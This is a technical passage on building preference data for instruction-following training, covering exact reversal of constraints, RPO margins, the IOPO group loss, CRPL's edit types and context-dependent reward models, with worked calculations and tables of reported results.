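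Suppose that partway through training, the log ratios for the first pair in the example are 3 for response 1 and 1 for response 2. The first term inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (3 - 1) = 0.2$, and the margin subtracted from it is $0.05 \times 2 = 0.1$. The loss is therefore $-\log \sigma(0.1)$, about 0.644. Without the margin it would be $-\log \sigma(0.2)$, about 0.598.

The margin also makes each training step larger. The step size is proportional to $\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the loss. This factor is 0.475 with the margin and 0.450 without it, an increase of 5–6%. If the responses differed on eight constraints and the log ratios were the same, the margin would be 0.4 and would make the step 22% larger. With these settings, the margin matters mainly for pairs that differ on many constraints.

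Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, had already proposed a more general version of this loss. Their offset can be any increasing function of the difference between two responses' scores, and an offset of zero gives ordinary DPO. They also showed that if each response's reward includes random noise from a Gumbel distribution, the number inside the logarithm is the probability that the chosen response's reward is higher by more than the offset. Training maximizes this probability, which in ordinary DPO is the probability that the chosen response's reward is higher at all. In the worked example, the chosen response has the higher reward with probability 0.550 and leads by more than 0.1 with probability 0.525.

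Amini and colleagues tested the offset by training GPT-2 Large, a small early model, to write positive film reviews. They trained it with and without the offset under many settings, then picked out the runs that produced the most positive reviews for a given amount of drift from the starting model. Between 66% and 100% of those runs used an offset, depending on the number of preference pairs. A classifier scored the reviews in that experiment, so the size of the difference between two scores had a definite meaning.

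A count of constraints is a cruder score because RPO's margin gives the same weight to a missing emoji and a reply in the wrong language. But the count agrees with the label, since the chosen response satisfies exactly $g$ more constraints than the rejected one under the edited prompt. Under the original prompt, the difference could be zero or negative.

### Writing an exact opposite

This method depends on reversing each constraint correctly. A response satisfies the exact opposite of a constraint if and only if it breaks the original.

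The exact opposite of the constraint "must end with an exclamation mark" is "must not end with an exclamation mark". If the edited prompt uses "must end with a period" instead, a response that ends with a question mark breaks both the original constraint and the new one. If that response is the chosen one, it violates the edited prompt, and if the rejected response ends with a period, the pair trains the model to prefer responses that break the new constraint.

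Li and colleagues sort edited instructions by whether the set of permissible responses contains the original set, partly overlaps with it, or is disjoint from it, meaning that no response satisfies both instructions. A reversed constraint must be disjoint from the original and must also permit every response that the original rules out. "Must end with a period" meets only the first condition, because a response can break both it and the original constraint.

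Small changes in wording decide whether an opposite is exact:

| Original | Exact opposite | Faulty opposite | Response that shows the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use fewer than 200 words | Use 200 words or more | Use more than 200 words | Exactly 200 words breaks both |
| Give at least three examples | Give at most two examples | Give at most three examples | Three examples satisfy both |
| Use exactly five bullet points | Use any number of bullet points except five | Use exactly four bullet points | Six bullet points break both |
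| Give every section a heading | Leave at least one section without a heading | Give no section a heading | Headings on half the sections break both |
| State the price and the delivery date | Leave out the price, the delivery date or both | Leave out both | The price alone breaks both |
| Use a professional tone | Avoid a professional tone | Be rude | A chatty, friendly reply breaks both |

If the opposite of a constraint is too narrow, some responses break both versions. The chosen response may be one of them and fail the prompt it is supposed to follow. If the opposite is too broad, some responses satisfy both versions. The chosen response still fully follows its prompt, because it broke the original constraint and the opposite accepts every response that did. But the rejected response may satisfy the opposite too. A model then learns nothing about that constraint from the pair, although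 the margin still includes it as a difference. A developer who is unsure how to word an opposite should therefore make it too broad rather than too narrow.

Huang and colleagues' prompt for generating the opposites has a fault of this milder type. One of its examples turns "at least three" into "at most three" and marks "at most twice" as wrong. But "at most twice" is the exact opposite, while "at most three" overlaps with the original, though only at three. Responses with exactly three are probably common, since a model asked for at least three examples will often stop there.

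An opposite has to be exact only if it must work for any response. A developer writing one for a particular response can use a narrower opposite. If the chosen response ends with a question mark, then "must end with a question mark" is a safe replacement for "must end with an exclamation mark". The chosen response satisfies it, and any response that satisfied the original breaks it. The replacement also sounds more like something a user would ask for than "leave at least one section without a heading" does. However, the developer needs a new edit for each response, whereas one exact opposite per constraint works for all five responses and both roles.

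### Conditions, permissions and constraints without an opposite

System messages contain many rules that apply only in certain cases, such as "if the customer asks for a refund, link to the refund policy". The natural opposite keeps the condition and reverses the action: "if the customer asks for a refund, do not link to the refund policy". Every response satisfies exactly one of these rules when the customer has asked for a refund, but satisfies both when the customer has asked about something else.

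That overlap does no harm as long as the judge marks a constraint as satisfied when it does not apply, as Huang and colleagues told theirs to do. All five responses then get the same verdict on that constraint, so the developer never reverses it and it never adds to the gap. If the judge instead marked such constraints as broken, the developer would reverse them even though they have nothing to do with the conversation.

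Some instructions have a condition that depends on the response itself, such as "if you use a list, number the items". A response with an unnumbered list breaks this rule, and a response without a list satisfies it. Both responses satisfy the reversed rule "if you use a list, do not number the items", so a preference pair made from them provides no training signal about numbering. The logical negation of the original rule is "use a list and do not number the items", which the unnumbered list satisfies and the response without a list breaks.

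Rules that refer to each other can also produce odd prompts. Suppose the instruction asks for a closing question and adds that the closing question should mention the refund. A response without a closing question breaks the first rule, while the second does not apply and counts as satisfied. The edited prompt then forbids a closing question but still requires the closing question to mention the refund. Such a prompt can confuse a reader, but it is not strictly contradictory, because the chosen response satisfies it. If the judge and the opposites are right, an edited prompt always has at least one valid answer.

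No response can break a permission such as "you may use emoji", because replies with and without emoji are both acceptable. The permission has no exact opposite, since an opposite would have to reject every response. A correct judge always marks the permission as satisfied, so it never needs reversing. A permission with a limit, such as "you may use up to two emoji", does have an opposite, "use at least three emoji", because a response can exceed the limit.

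Other lines in a prompt have no useful opposite. "You are the assistant of a shoe shop" gives background rather than a requirement. Reversing the basic task would tell the model not to reply to the customer, which leaves it with nothing to write. "Do not reveal customers' addresses" and "give correct prices" can be reversed, but training on the reversed versions would reward the model for leaking data or making up prices. A developer can leave such lines unchanged by keeping only responses that satisfy them, and still reverse the other lines.

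### How often the reversals were right

Huang and colleagues checked 500 reversals and rated 85.2% perfect, 4.0% acceptable and 8.4% bad. In the remaining 2.4%, the original constraint could not be reversed. One reversal rated bad turned "at least one metaphor" into "a maximum of one". The rating is correct, because a response with exactly one metaphor satisfies both constraints, but Huang and colleagues recommend the same kind of reversal for "at least three" in their own prompt. If the raters sometimes followed that example, some of the reversals they rated perfect also overlap with the original constraints.

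The rates apply to single constraints, but an edited prompt often contains several reversals. If 89.2% of reversals are at least acceptable and errors are independent, every reversal is acceptable in about 80% of prompts with two and about 63% of prompts with four. Weak models need more reversals, so their data would contain more faulty prompts.

A faulty reversal does not always produce a faulty pair. "A maximum of one metaphor" works when the chosen response has no metaphor and the rejected one has three, and fails only when the rejected response has exactly one. The share of faulty pairs should therefore be smaller than the share of prompts with a faulty reversal. Even with these faults, RPO beat ordinary DPO by 4.6 points on SysBench with Llama-3.1 8B.

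It still makes sense to check the opposites, because language models have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), recent models gave the same answer to negated questions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", as to the ordinary versions in 37% to 71% of cases. Recalling a fact is a different task from rewriting a constraint, and the audit suggests that models are much better at the rewriting. But a judge that checks responses against the opposites also has to handle negation.

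The developer can check a reversed constraint using the five responses they already have. The judge tests each response against the reversed constraint, and every verdict should be the opposite of the verdict on the original. If a response with one metaphor passes both "at least one metaphor" and "a maximum of one", the reversed constraint is faulty. If none of the five responses has exactly one metaphor, the check misses this fault, but then the fault cannot affect any pair built from those responses. The check needs up to five more verdicts for each reversed constraint, and the judge can make mistakes in those as well.

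*Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) focuses on near misses, responses that satisfy at least half of the constraints but not all of them. The model being trained corrects its own failed response with hints from a stronger model, and the corrected and failed versions form an ordinary pair under the original prompt. The stronger model then writes a new prompt that the failed response does fulfil. If this prompt passes validation, it yields a second pair in which the failed response is the chosen one. Otherwise, the near miss still provides the first pair.

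### Deleting the broken constraints instead

A developer can also delete the constraints that a response broke instead of reversing them. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Replay Failures as Successes*, using reinforcement learning, which trains the model on a reward for each response rather than on preference pairs. They adapted hindsight experience replay, a 2017 technique for other kinds of learning agents, which treats the result an agent reached as if it had been the goal.

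For each instruction, the model generated six responses, and a response received a reward of 1 only if it satisfied every constraint. The researchers then took two of the failed responses, deleted from each one's instruction the constraints it had broken, and trained on the responses again with a reward of 1. Early in training they favoured responses for which the model's uncertainty was high, and later they gave more weight to responses that satisfied most of the constraints. Because the same response received no reward under the full instruction and a full reward under the shortened one, the method focuses training on the removed constraints.

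Training with replay raised the share of instructions that Qwen2.5 7B Instruct followed in IFEval, a test with constraints that a program can check, from 72.6% to 81.0%. On IFBench, a harder test of the same type, its score rose from 26.2% to 35.8%. Reinforcement learning with a simpler reward, the share of satisfied constraints, reached 77.3% on IFEval and 31.6% on IFBench. Replaying failed responses at random reached 79.5% and 33.7%, so about half of the advantage over the simpler reward came from replay itself and the rest from choosing which responses to replay.

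Deleting the broken constraints is safer than reversing them because a shorter list of constraints is nearly always a sensible request, but it loses some of the contrast between the responses. In the worked example, deleting the two constraints that response 1 broke leaves "fewer than 200 words" and "end with a question". Response 1 satisfies both, and response 2 fails on length. The metaphor no longer counts, so the gap falls from 2 to 1. Deletion draws contrast only from the constraints on which the chosen response was better, while reversal also uses those on which it was worse. If the rejected response satisfied everything that the chosen one did and more, deletion leaves no difference between them, but reversal still gives a valid pair.

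### Adding constraints that a response already satisfies

Adding constraints to a prompt can also make it fit a response. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models*, took good responses to simple instructions and looked for constraints that the responses already satisfied. For example, a 180-word reply with numbered steps and no question marks satisfies a request for 150 to 200 words, numbered steps and no question marks, even if the original instruction didn't include those constraints.

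The CRAB dataset starts from responses of more than 300 words in four existing datasets. Llama-3 70B Instruct proposed constraints of 13 types, such as style, grammar and structure, and then checked whether the response satisfied each one. Python scripts produced another six types, including length and keywords, by measuring the response and filling in a template. The researchers removed near duplicates and usually added six to eight constraints to each instruction. The finished dataset has 13,500 examples with an average of 7.1 constraints.

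CRAB and RPO both rely on it being easier to describe what a response does than to write one that meets given constraints. But CRAB has no rejected responses. The model learns by imitating the single response, as in context distillation. It also learns the reverse task of writing the constraints from the instruction and the response. Mistral 7B, trained on CRAB and ordinary chatbot conversations, averaged 54.5% on IFEval, or 52.1% without the reverse task. An earlier team's model, trained on the conversations alone, averaged 46.3%, but it may have been based on a different version of Mistral.

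Adding constraints to an instruction after the response is written can give better text than reversing them, because the response can be written without constraints. Qi and colleagues had Llama-3 70B answer 100 instructions with and without their constraints, and GPT-4o graded the answers for engagement, clarity, fluency and coherence. The answers written under constraints received full marks less often. One of them contained the placeholder "[database name]" where the unconstrained answer gave details. RPO's responses all come from prompts full of constraints, so they may have the same weakness, and reversing the constraints afterwards does not fix it.

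Added constraints can only describe what the existing responses already do. If few of the responses imitate Shakespeare, few of the constraints will require it. On the style questions in FollowBench, another test of complex instructions, the CRAB model did clearly worse than a model trained on responses that GPT-4 wrote to fit given constraints. RPO's constraints come from the instructions, so they can cover requests that the model almost never fulfils. For those requests, though, the training data mostly contains the constraint in reversed form.

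Added constraints need checking, just as opposite constraints do. Qi and colleagues reviewed 50 examples by hand and found few errors, but one example printed in their paper pairs a requirement that every word have at least 15 characters with a response that begins "One easy J Perm PLL algorithm".

Adding constraints could also strengthen a preference pair. Suppose response 1 in the worked example gives the parcel's tracking number and response 2 does not. Adding "include the tracking number" to the first edited prompt raises the gap from 2 to 3 without reversing another constraint, and a real shop might make that request. The addition helps only if the rejected response breaks it, so the developer has to look for constraints that one response meets and the other does not.

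## Pairing two related instructions and swapping their responses

Reversal means writing a prompt to suit each of two existing responses. A developer can also start with two instructions that differ in a few constraints, obtain a good response to each, and use each response as the rejected one for the other instruction.

Suppose one version of the parcel instruction requires the reply to end with a question, such as whether the customer wants a refund, and another requires it to end with the shop's phone number. A good reply to either instruction breaks one constraint of the other, so the two replies form a preference pair under each instruction. A real shop might write either instruction, which is not always true of a prompt with reversed constraints. Neither reply is bad on purpose, so a model can only distinguish the chosen reply from the rejected one by using the constraint that changed.

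### How IOPO builds its groups

Zhang and colleagues proposed this approach in 2024 as IOPO (input-output preference optimization) and published the final version in 2025. (A different team developed the method that replays failed responses.) They first built a dataset called TRACE. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a large open model from Alibaba, added constraints to simple public instructions, drawing on 26 kinds such as tone, target audience and output format. The model then answered each instruction and scored its answer from 0 to 10 on every constraint. Zhang and colleagues kept only the instructions whose answer received full marks.

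TRACE has 119,345 training instructions, with an average of 4.36 constraints each. Nearly three quarters have three to five constraints and about 1.3% have nine or more, so a model trained on TRACE gets little practice with very long instructions. Human annotators checked a separate test set of 1,042 instructions, which have an average of 4.89 constraints each.

Each TRACE instruction $x_1$, with its response $y_1$, is the starting point for a group.

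1. Pick one of three operations at random: add constraints, delete some, or revise some. Qwen2-72B applies it, with the aim that $y_1$ no longer complies. The result is $x_2$.
2. The same model writes a response $y_2$ to $x_2$.
3. It scores $y_2$, and only responses with full marks remain.
4. It checks whether the whole group makes sense.

This gives four combinations of instruction and response. Two are matched, $(x_1,y_1)$ and $(x_2,y_2)$, and two are swapped, $(x_1,y_2)$ and $(x_2,y_1)$.

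Of the three operations, only revision reliably makes both swapped combinations wrong. If the model adds "mention the refund policy" to the list, a response that satisfies the longer list also satisfies the shorter one, so there is no reason to reject $y_2$ as an answer to $x_1$. Deletion has the reverse problem. Because $y_1$ satisfied the full list, it also satisfies whatever remains, so the model can almost never follow the request to delete constraints until $y_1$ stops complying. Li and colleagues, who also pair instructions, classify IOPO's edits as disjoint, but addition and deletion normally leave responses that satisfy both instructions. The final check may have removed many of these groups.

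### Comparing two groups

IOPO applies the Bradley-Terry model to groups instead of single responses. A group's reward is the sum of the rewards in it, so the probability that the matched group beats the swapped group is

$$P = \sigma\big(r(x_1,y_1) + r(x_2,y_2) - r(x_1,y_2) - r(x_2,y_1)\big).$$

In DPO's expression for the reward, every reward includes the term $\beta \log Z$ for its prompt. Each prompt appears once in the matched group and once in the swapped group. Both groups therefore contain $\beta \log Z(x_1) + \beta \log Z(x_2)$, which drops out of the difference. The remaining terms form two margins:

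$$m_1 = \beta\big[s_\theta(x_1,y_1) - s_\theta(x_1,y_2)\big], \qquad m_2 = \beta\big[s_\theta(x_2,y_2) - s_\theta(x_2,y_1)\big],$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IOPO}} = -\log \sigma(m_1 + m_2).$$

Each margin is what ordinary DPO would put inside $\sigma$ for one of the two preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues write the loss in a longer but equivalent form that counts every combination twice and then halves the total.

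The cancellation fails if a developer takes a single response and compares how well it fits two prompts:

$$r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_1) = \beta\big[s_\theta(x_1,y_1) - s_\theta(x_2,y_1)\big] + \beta \log \frac{Z(x_1)}{Z(x_2)}.$$

$Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses, so it is larger for prompts that the reference model answers well. Suppose a perfect response gets a reward of 1, any other response gets 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the reference model answers $x_1$ perfectly half the time and $x_2$ only 5% of the time, the leftover term is about 0.23. Omitting this term from the loss throws the comparison off by that amount, and the error varies from one pair of prompts to the next.

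This problem has received most attention in work on models that take images, where developers often compare the same response paired with an original image and with an altered one. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) writes out the leftover term and calls the usual loss biased. It instead shows the model both images at once and tells it which one to use, so that the two responses share one input. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) pairs two similar images, swaps their responses as IOPO does, and adds two separate DPO losses. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024), which compares responses to different text prompts, accepts the mismatch and uses weights to limit its effect. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*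 (2024) points out that training on single responses leaves no second $Z$ to cancel the first, so the model has to learn the term.

### What the group comparison adds

Zhang and colleagues argue that DPO learns only which output is better, while IOPO also learns which input a response fits. They base this on another way of grouping the same terms:

$$m_1 + m_2 = \beta\big[s_\theta(x_1,y_1) - s_\theta(x_2,y_1)\big] + \beta\big[s_\theta(x_2,y_2) - s_\theta(x_1,y_2)\big].$$

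Each bracket now compares one response under two instructions. But the brackets contain the same four log ratios in a different order, and two ordinary DPO losses on the swapped pairs also contain all four, so the loss has no extra term about inputs.

The swapped data already force a model to use the instructions, as RPO's exchange of roles does. If the changed constraint had no effect on the model, $m_2$ would equal $-m_1$, and neither the IOPO loss nor the sum of two DPO losses could fall below its starting value.

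DPO gives each pair its own step-size weight $\sigma(-z)$, while IOPO uses one weight for the whole group, with $z = m_1 + m_2$. Suppose the model strongly prefers the right response to the first instruction ($m_1 = 3$) but still prefers the wrong one for the second ($m_2 = -1$).

| Loss | Weight on the first pair | Weight on the second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate DPO losses | 0.05 | 0.73 |
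| IOPO | 0.12 | 0.12 |

With separate losses, most of the gradient comes from the pair that the model gets wrong. The IOPO loss is small because the large margin on the first pair offsets the error on the second. If training makes $y_1$ more likely under both instructions by the same factor, $m_1$ rises and $m_2$ falls by the same amount, so the IOPO loss does not change. If IOPO learns more about inputs than DPO does, it is only because a general preference for one response over the other does not affect its loss. This also means that the model may still choose the wrong response to one of the instructions.

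That tolerance could help with faulty groups. When $x_2$ only adds a constraint, both responses satisfy $x_1$, so $m_1$ should be about zero. The group label is still right because $y_1$ fails $x_2$, so the matched group has one more success than the swapped group. If $m_1 = 0$ and $m_2 = 3$, IOPO gives both pairs a weight of 0.05. Separate DPO gives the tied pair a weight of 0.5 and keeps training the model to prefer one of two equally good responses.

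For images, Liu and colleagues took the opposite approach and penalized the squared difference between the two margins, which discourages the model from making up for a small margin on one pair with a large margin on the other. Without the penalty, the rate of made-up content on MMHal-Bench, a test with 96 images, rose from 42.7% to 54.2%. The other rates and accuracies they report moved by less than 3 points, so the evidence for the penalty is weak. *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* (2025) also uses each image as the correct input for its own response. Otherwise a model could lower its loss by learning to reject edited images, whatever they show. An odd-sounding edited instruction could provide the same shortcut if it appeared only on the losing side.

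### IOPO's results on the same pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1 8B Instruct and tested them on TRACE, IFEval, CFBench and ComplexBench, another test of instructions with many constraints. Averaged over both models, IOPO scored 8.15 points higher on TRACE and 5.91 points higher on the other tests than supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the TRACE responses. It beat DPO by 2.18 points on TRACE and 2.83 points on the other tests.

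This DPO baseline used different data as well as a different loss. To get its rejected responses, Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen2-72B for an answer that followed the constraints less well than the good one. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues also got a weaker judge from deliberately bad answers than from answers to a similar question. Zhang and colleagues' ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, include a fairer comparison. One ablation applies the ordinary DPO loss to both swapped pairs, and another uses only the input comparison, with its leftover $Z$ term.

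For each model, the table gives the percentage of multi-constraint TRACE instructions it followed completely, its strict accuracy on IFEval, and the mean of its eight scores in the paper.

| Training | Qwen2: TRACE | Qwen2: IFEval | Qwen2: mean | Llama: TRACE | Llama: IFEval | Llama: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 51.6 | 58.5 | 52.9 | 74.3 | 61.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.1 | 52.3 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 71.0 | 66.0 |
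| DPO, deliberately worse responses | 67.2 | 52.7 | 63.9 | 69.2 | 71.5 | 69.5 |
| DPO, swapped responses | 67.1 | 56.7 | 65.2 | 69.0 | 77.9 | 70.6 |
| Input comparison only | 66.7 | 55.1 | 64.6 | 69.6 | 77.3 | 70.7 |
| IOPO | 68.9 | 59.9 | 66.7 | 70.7 | 78.2 | 72.0 |

The swapped responses account for a little under half of IOPO's average lead over the DPO baseline, and the group loss accounts for the rest. The swapped responses mattered more on IFEval, which a program scores. With Llama, they raised accuracy by 6.4 points, and the group loss added only 0.3. Training with the deliberately worse responses left Llama below its starting score on IFEval.

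The group loss raised the mean by about 1.5 points for each model. This gain is modest and appears to come from one training run per method, but it was similar for both models. It could be due to the tolerance of tied pairs or the different size of the training steps, and none of the ablations separates these explanations.

The input comparison did about as well as DPO on the same data despite its leftover term. Zhang and colleagues trained it in both directions, once for each response, so the leftover terms had opposite signs and may have partly offset each other. The two instructions in a group are also similar, which should keep the terms small.

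IOPO needs about twice as much memory as DPO because it processes four instruction-response combinations at once, and training took 34 hours, compared with 26 for DPO. A shortened version that leaves out $(x_2,y_2)$ has a leftover $Z$ term, needs 1.5 times DPO's memory, and scored 0.48 points lower than full IOPO on average.

Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *STAIF*, reuse the TRACE list of constraint types but object that IOPO treats every constraint alike. To produce rejected responses, they remove or invert a subjective constraint in the instruction, such as an encouraging tone, and have a model answer the edited versions. Training compares each chosen response with several rejected ones at once. A second stage uses reinforcement learning to train the model on the constraints that a program can check. The edited instructions are used only to generate rejected responses, never as training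 prompts, so the method does not swap responses between instructions.

### When the situation decides which response is better

The second instruction can keep the user's request and change the circumstances instead of a constraint. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built the reasonable preference reversal dataset from such cases in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. One request is for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. In one scenario, a student is finishing a project for a nutrition class, and in the other, the student is preparing for a business competition. One response covers vitamins and the history of the dish, and the other covers sales and supply chains. Each response is better in one scenario, and without a scenario there is no right choice between them.

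Pitis and colleagues started with 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria that reasonable people might apply and two responses, each better on a different criterion. The researchers told it to avoid direct opposites such as "concise" and "detailed". GPT-4 Turbo then checked every case against five requirements, after being warned that most would fail, and about 32,000 remained. Next, it wrote a scenario of up to 100 words for each criterion, which had to imply the criterion without stating it, and checked the results again. If one side of a pair failed, the researchers discarded both.

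This left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. The researchers judged 100 cases of each type without seeing the labels and agreed with the labels in 97% of the criteria cases and 95% of the scenario cases. They had aimed for clear cases, so the cases in the dataset are easier to judge than many real disagreements.

They used the data to train reward models, not a model that writes responses. The main one started from a 7-billion-parameter reward model based on Mistral. The table shows how often each model picked the better response when given the context.

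| Test | Before training | After training | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal dataset, criteria | 86.7% | 98.5% | 90.1% |
| Reversal dataset, scenarios | 74.9% | 96.2% | 74.8% |
| Multifaceted Bench (responses written for different system messages) | 67.9% | 78.7% | 64.0% |
| RewardBench with a short description of each category | 83.3% | 87.1% | 82.1% |
| Chatbot Arena with contexts guessed by GPT-4 | 79.3% | 78.1% | 77.1% |

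The first two gains come partly from training on the same kind of data. Multifaceted Bench is better evidence because another team built it and its cases also depend on context. On Chatbot Arena, a set of real users' choices, training helped only when GPT-4 had seen the user's choice before writing the context, so the context partly revealed the answer.

A comparison with other training data suggests that the reversals mattered. Pitis and colleagues trained the same model on 40,000 examples from an earlier dataset that also included criteria, but in which a judge could usually pick the preferred response without seeing them. Training on this dataset lowered the model's accuracy on Multifaceted Bench to 64.1%. On RewardBench, models trained on the two kinds of data did equally well, so reversals seem to help mainly when the better response depends on the context.

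Every case comes in two versions, but the researchers picked one side at random from each pair of criteria and each pair of scenarios. This random choice balances response styles across many cases, much as IOPO's swap balances them within each group.

The trained model still did not follow context fully. When an added instruction asked for bad examples and told the model to rate poor responses higher, it still favored the normally preferred response in 52% of Chatbot Arena cases, down from 65% before training, and in 29% of cases on another test, down from 51%.

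### Judging the context and acting on it

The context can also be a record of a user's earlier choices. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo turn 32 choices into a written profile. Their reward model predicted 76% of the user's other preferences with the profile and 53% without it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, studied reward models that receive the choices directly, as pairs of chosen and rejected responses. They swapped the labels in these pairs so that the pairs described a user with the opposite tastes. The models kept 86% of the predictions that had been correct before the swap.

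The models were not ignoring the earlier pairs. In one dataset, including them raised accuracy on the training examples from 48% to 97%. They seem to have picked up cues such as the topics a user asked about, without learning which response the user preferred. Wang and colleagues' remedy is to adjust a small part of the model's weights for each user. With $k^+$ and $k^-$ for the model's internal representations of a chosen and a rejected response, and $v$ for a direction associated with high reward, each earlier pair changes the weights by

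$$\Delta W = \eta\, v\,(k^+ - k^-)^\top,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the change. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of this update, so the direction of the preference has to enter the weights. The method beat the best alternatives by up to 5.85 points.

A model that judges responses well in context may still write unsuitable ones. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested eight recent models on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same request and stored user preference, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. When the models chose among four written replies, they were right in both situations for 24% to 66% of pairs. When they wrote their own replies, both were suitable in only 4% to 18% of the pairs that the researchers scored. These rates are not directly comparable because they use different scoring rules. But the models applied the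 preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the scored pairs, and they did so just as often in pairs where the same model had chosen the right replies.

In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit for the self-serve urn at a market and asks what to order. Claude Opus 5 picked the reply that recommended the urn, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop.

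## Choosing what kind of change to make and how large

The responses that satisfy all of an instruction's constraints make up its permissible response set. Editing the instruction can widen this set, narrow it, shift it so that the old and new sets partly overlap, or replace it with a disjoint set. The table gives an example of each for the constraint "between 100 and 200 words", with the rest of the instruction unchanged.

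| Edit | New constraint | Lengths that satisfy only the original | Lengths that satisfy both | Lengths that satisfy only the new constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widen | Between 50 and 250 words | None | 100–200 | 50–99 and 201–250 |
| Narrow | Between 120 and 150 words | 100–119 and 151–200 | 120–150 | None |
| Partial overlap | Between 150 and 300 words | 100–149 | 150–200 | 201–300 |
| Disjoint | More than 200 words | 100–200 | None | 201 or more |

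The disjoint edit in the table is not an exact reversal, because an 80-word reply violates both versions of the instruction. The exact reversal is "fewer than 100 words or more than 200".

### Sampling from every region

Li and colleagues argue that earlier methods either ignored these relations or used only disjoint edits. Their method, cross-relational preference learning (CRPL), uses all four kinds. DeepSeek V3.1, a large open model, lists the constraints that a program can check in an instruction. It then tries to rewrite the instruction once for each constraint and each kind of edit. One narrowing example changes "at least 2" to "at least 5". A constraint such as "reply in English" can't be tightened, so the model keeps it and adds another, such as "use only lowercase letters". An exact requirement, such as "write exactly 10 words", gets no partial-overlap version. The paper repeats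 the narrowing prompt where the prompts for widening and disjoint edits should be, so it is unclear how the model was told to make those edits.

DeepSeek also writes the responses, and small programs check which instructions each one satisfies. Let $A$ be the permissible set of the original instruction $x$, and $B$ that of the edited instruction $\hat{x}$. The set $B \setminus A$ contains the responses that satisfy only the edited instruction. CRPL then builds pairs by this rule:

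$$\text{under } x:\; y_w \in A,\; y_l \in B \setminus A; \qquad \text{under } \hat{x}:\; y_w \in B,\; y_l \in A \setminus B.$$

Three replies of 120, 180 and 250 words give four preference pairs with the partial-overlap edit from the table. Under the original prompt, the 120-word and 180-word replies are each preferred to the 250-word one. Under the edited prompt, the 180-word and 250-word replies are each preferred to the 120-word one. Without the 180-word reply, a model could lower its loss by learning that one prompt calls for a short reply and the other for a long one. The pairs that include the 180-word reply give it more information about where the limits lie.

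The same rule yields fewer pairs for the other edits. A disjoint edit has no overlap to sample from, which leaves the same two swapped pairs that IOPO uses. After a widening edit, every response that satisfies the original prompt also satisfies the edited one, so pairs exist only under the original. A narrowing edit reverses this, so pairs exist only under the edited prompt.

Unlike swapped pairs, these one-sided pairs don't protect against accidental differences between responses. The 180-word reply is chosen under both prompts and never rejected, so if it happens to be friendlier than the others, training also rewards friendliness.

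### What each kind of edit contributed

To measure the value of each kind of edit, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with DPO on pairs built from 433 IFEval instructions and tested it on the other 108. They then removed one kind at a time.

| Training data | Instructions followed completely | Change from all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 90.7% | |
| Without narrowing | 85.9% | −4.8 |
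| Without widening | 84.7% | −6.0 |
| Without partial overlap | 84.3% | −6.4 |
| Without disjoint edits | 82.9% | −7.8 |
| No training | 71.2% | −19.5 |

The four losses add up to 25 points, more than the 19.5 points gained from training, so they cannot be separate contributions. Some of each loss may reflect a smaller dataset, because CRPL's accuracy rose with more data and the paper does not say whether the researchers replaced the pairs they removed.

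The ranking of the four kinds is also uncertain. The runs without narrowing and without disjoint edits differ by 3 points, or about three test instructions. All four losses are measured from the same 90.7%, so if that score was high by luck, every loss is exaggerated. The evidence for using several kinds is therefore stronger than the evidence that disjoint edits matter most.

A separate experiment used partial overlap as a case study. With all four types of pair, the model followed 81.3% of instructions, and leaving out any one type lowered this by 2 to 4 percentage points.

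Training also raised accuracy on edited instructions, from 51.2% to 68.8% on disjoint edits and from 53.7% to 68.8% on narrowed ones. Accuracy rose least on widened instructions, from 58.8% to 67.5%. The untrained model did worse on widened instructions than on the originals, even though any response that satisfies an original should satisfy its widened version. The edited test set must differ in some other way, perhaps in its choice of instructions or in awkward wording.

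### Dropping, negating and substituting

Dropping a constraint can only widen the set of acceptable responses, so MuSC's rejected response may still satisfy the full instruction. Dropping more constraints makes this less likely. If a response has a 30% chance of satisfying each dropped constraint, as in the earlier closing-question example, and the outcomes are independent, it satisfies all three of three dropped constraints only about 3% of the time. But dropping more constraints also moves the rejected response further from the original request. Huang and colleagues varied the share of constraints that MuSC dropped from 10% to 50%. The CFBench score rose at first and then fell slightly, while the AlpacaEval 2.0 score fell considerably at the higher shares. They settled on dropping 30% of constraints, which is about one out of four or three out of ten.

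Asking for the opposite of a constraint should produce a rejected response that breaks it more reliably. To test this, MuSC also generated rejected responses from two other sets of instructions, one with constraints negated and one with constraints replaced by unrelated ones. In the table, each model's first two scores come from CFBench, and the third is its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

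| Change to the constraints | Llama-3 8B: constraints met | Llama-3 8B: all met | Llama-3 8B: win rate | Qwen2 7B: constraints met | Qwen2 7B: all met | Qwen2 7B: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 64% | 24% | 21.1% | 74% | 36% | 15.5% |
| Drop | 71% | 34% | 23.4% | 79% | 43% | 19.3% |
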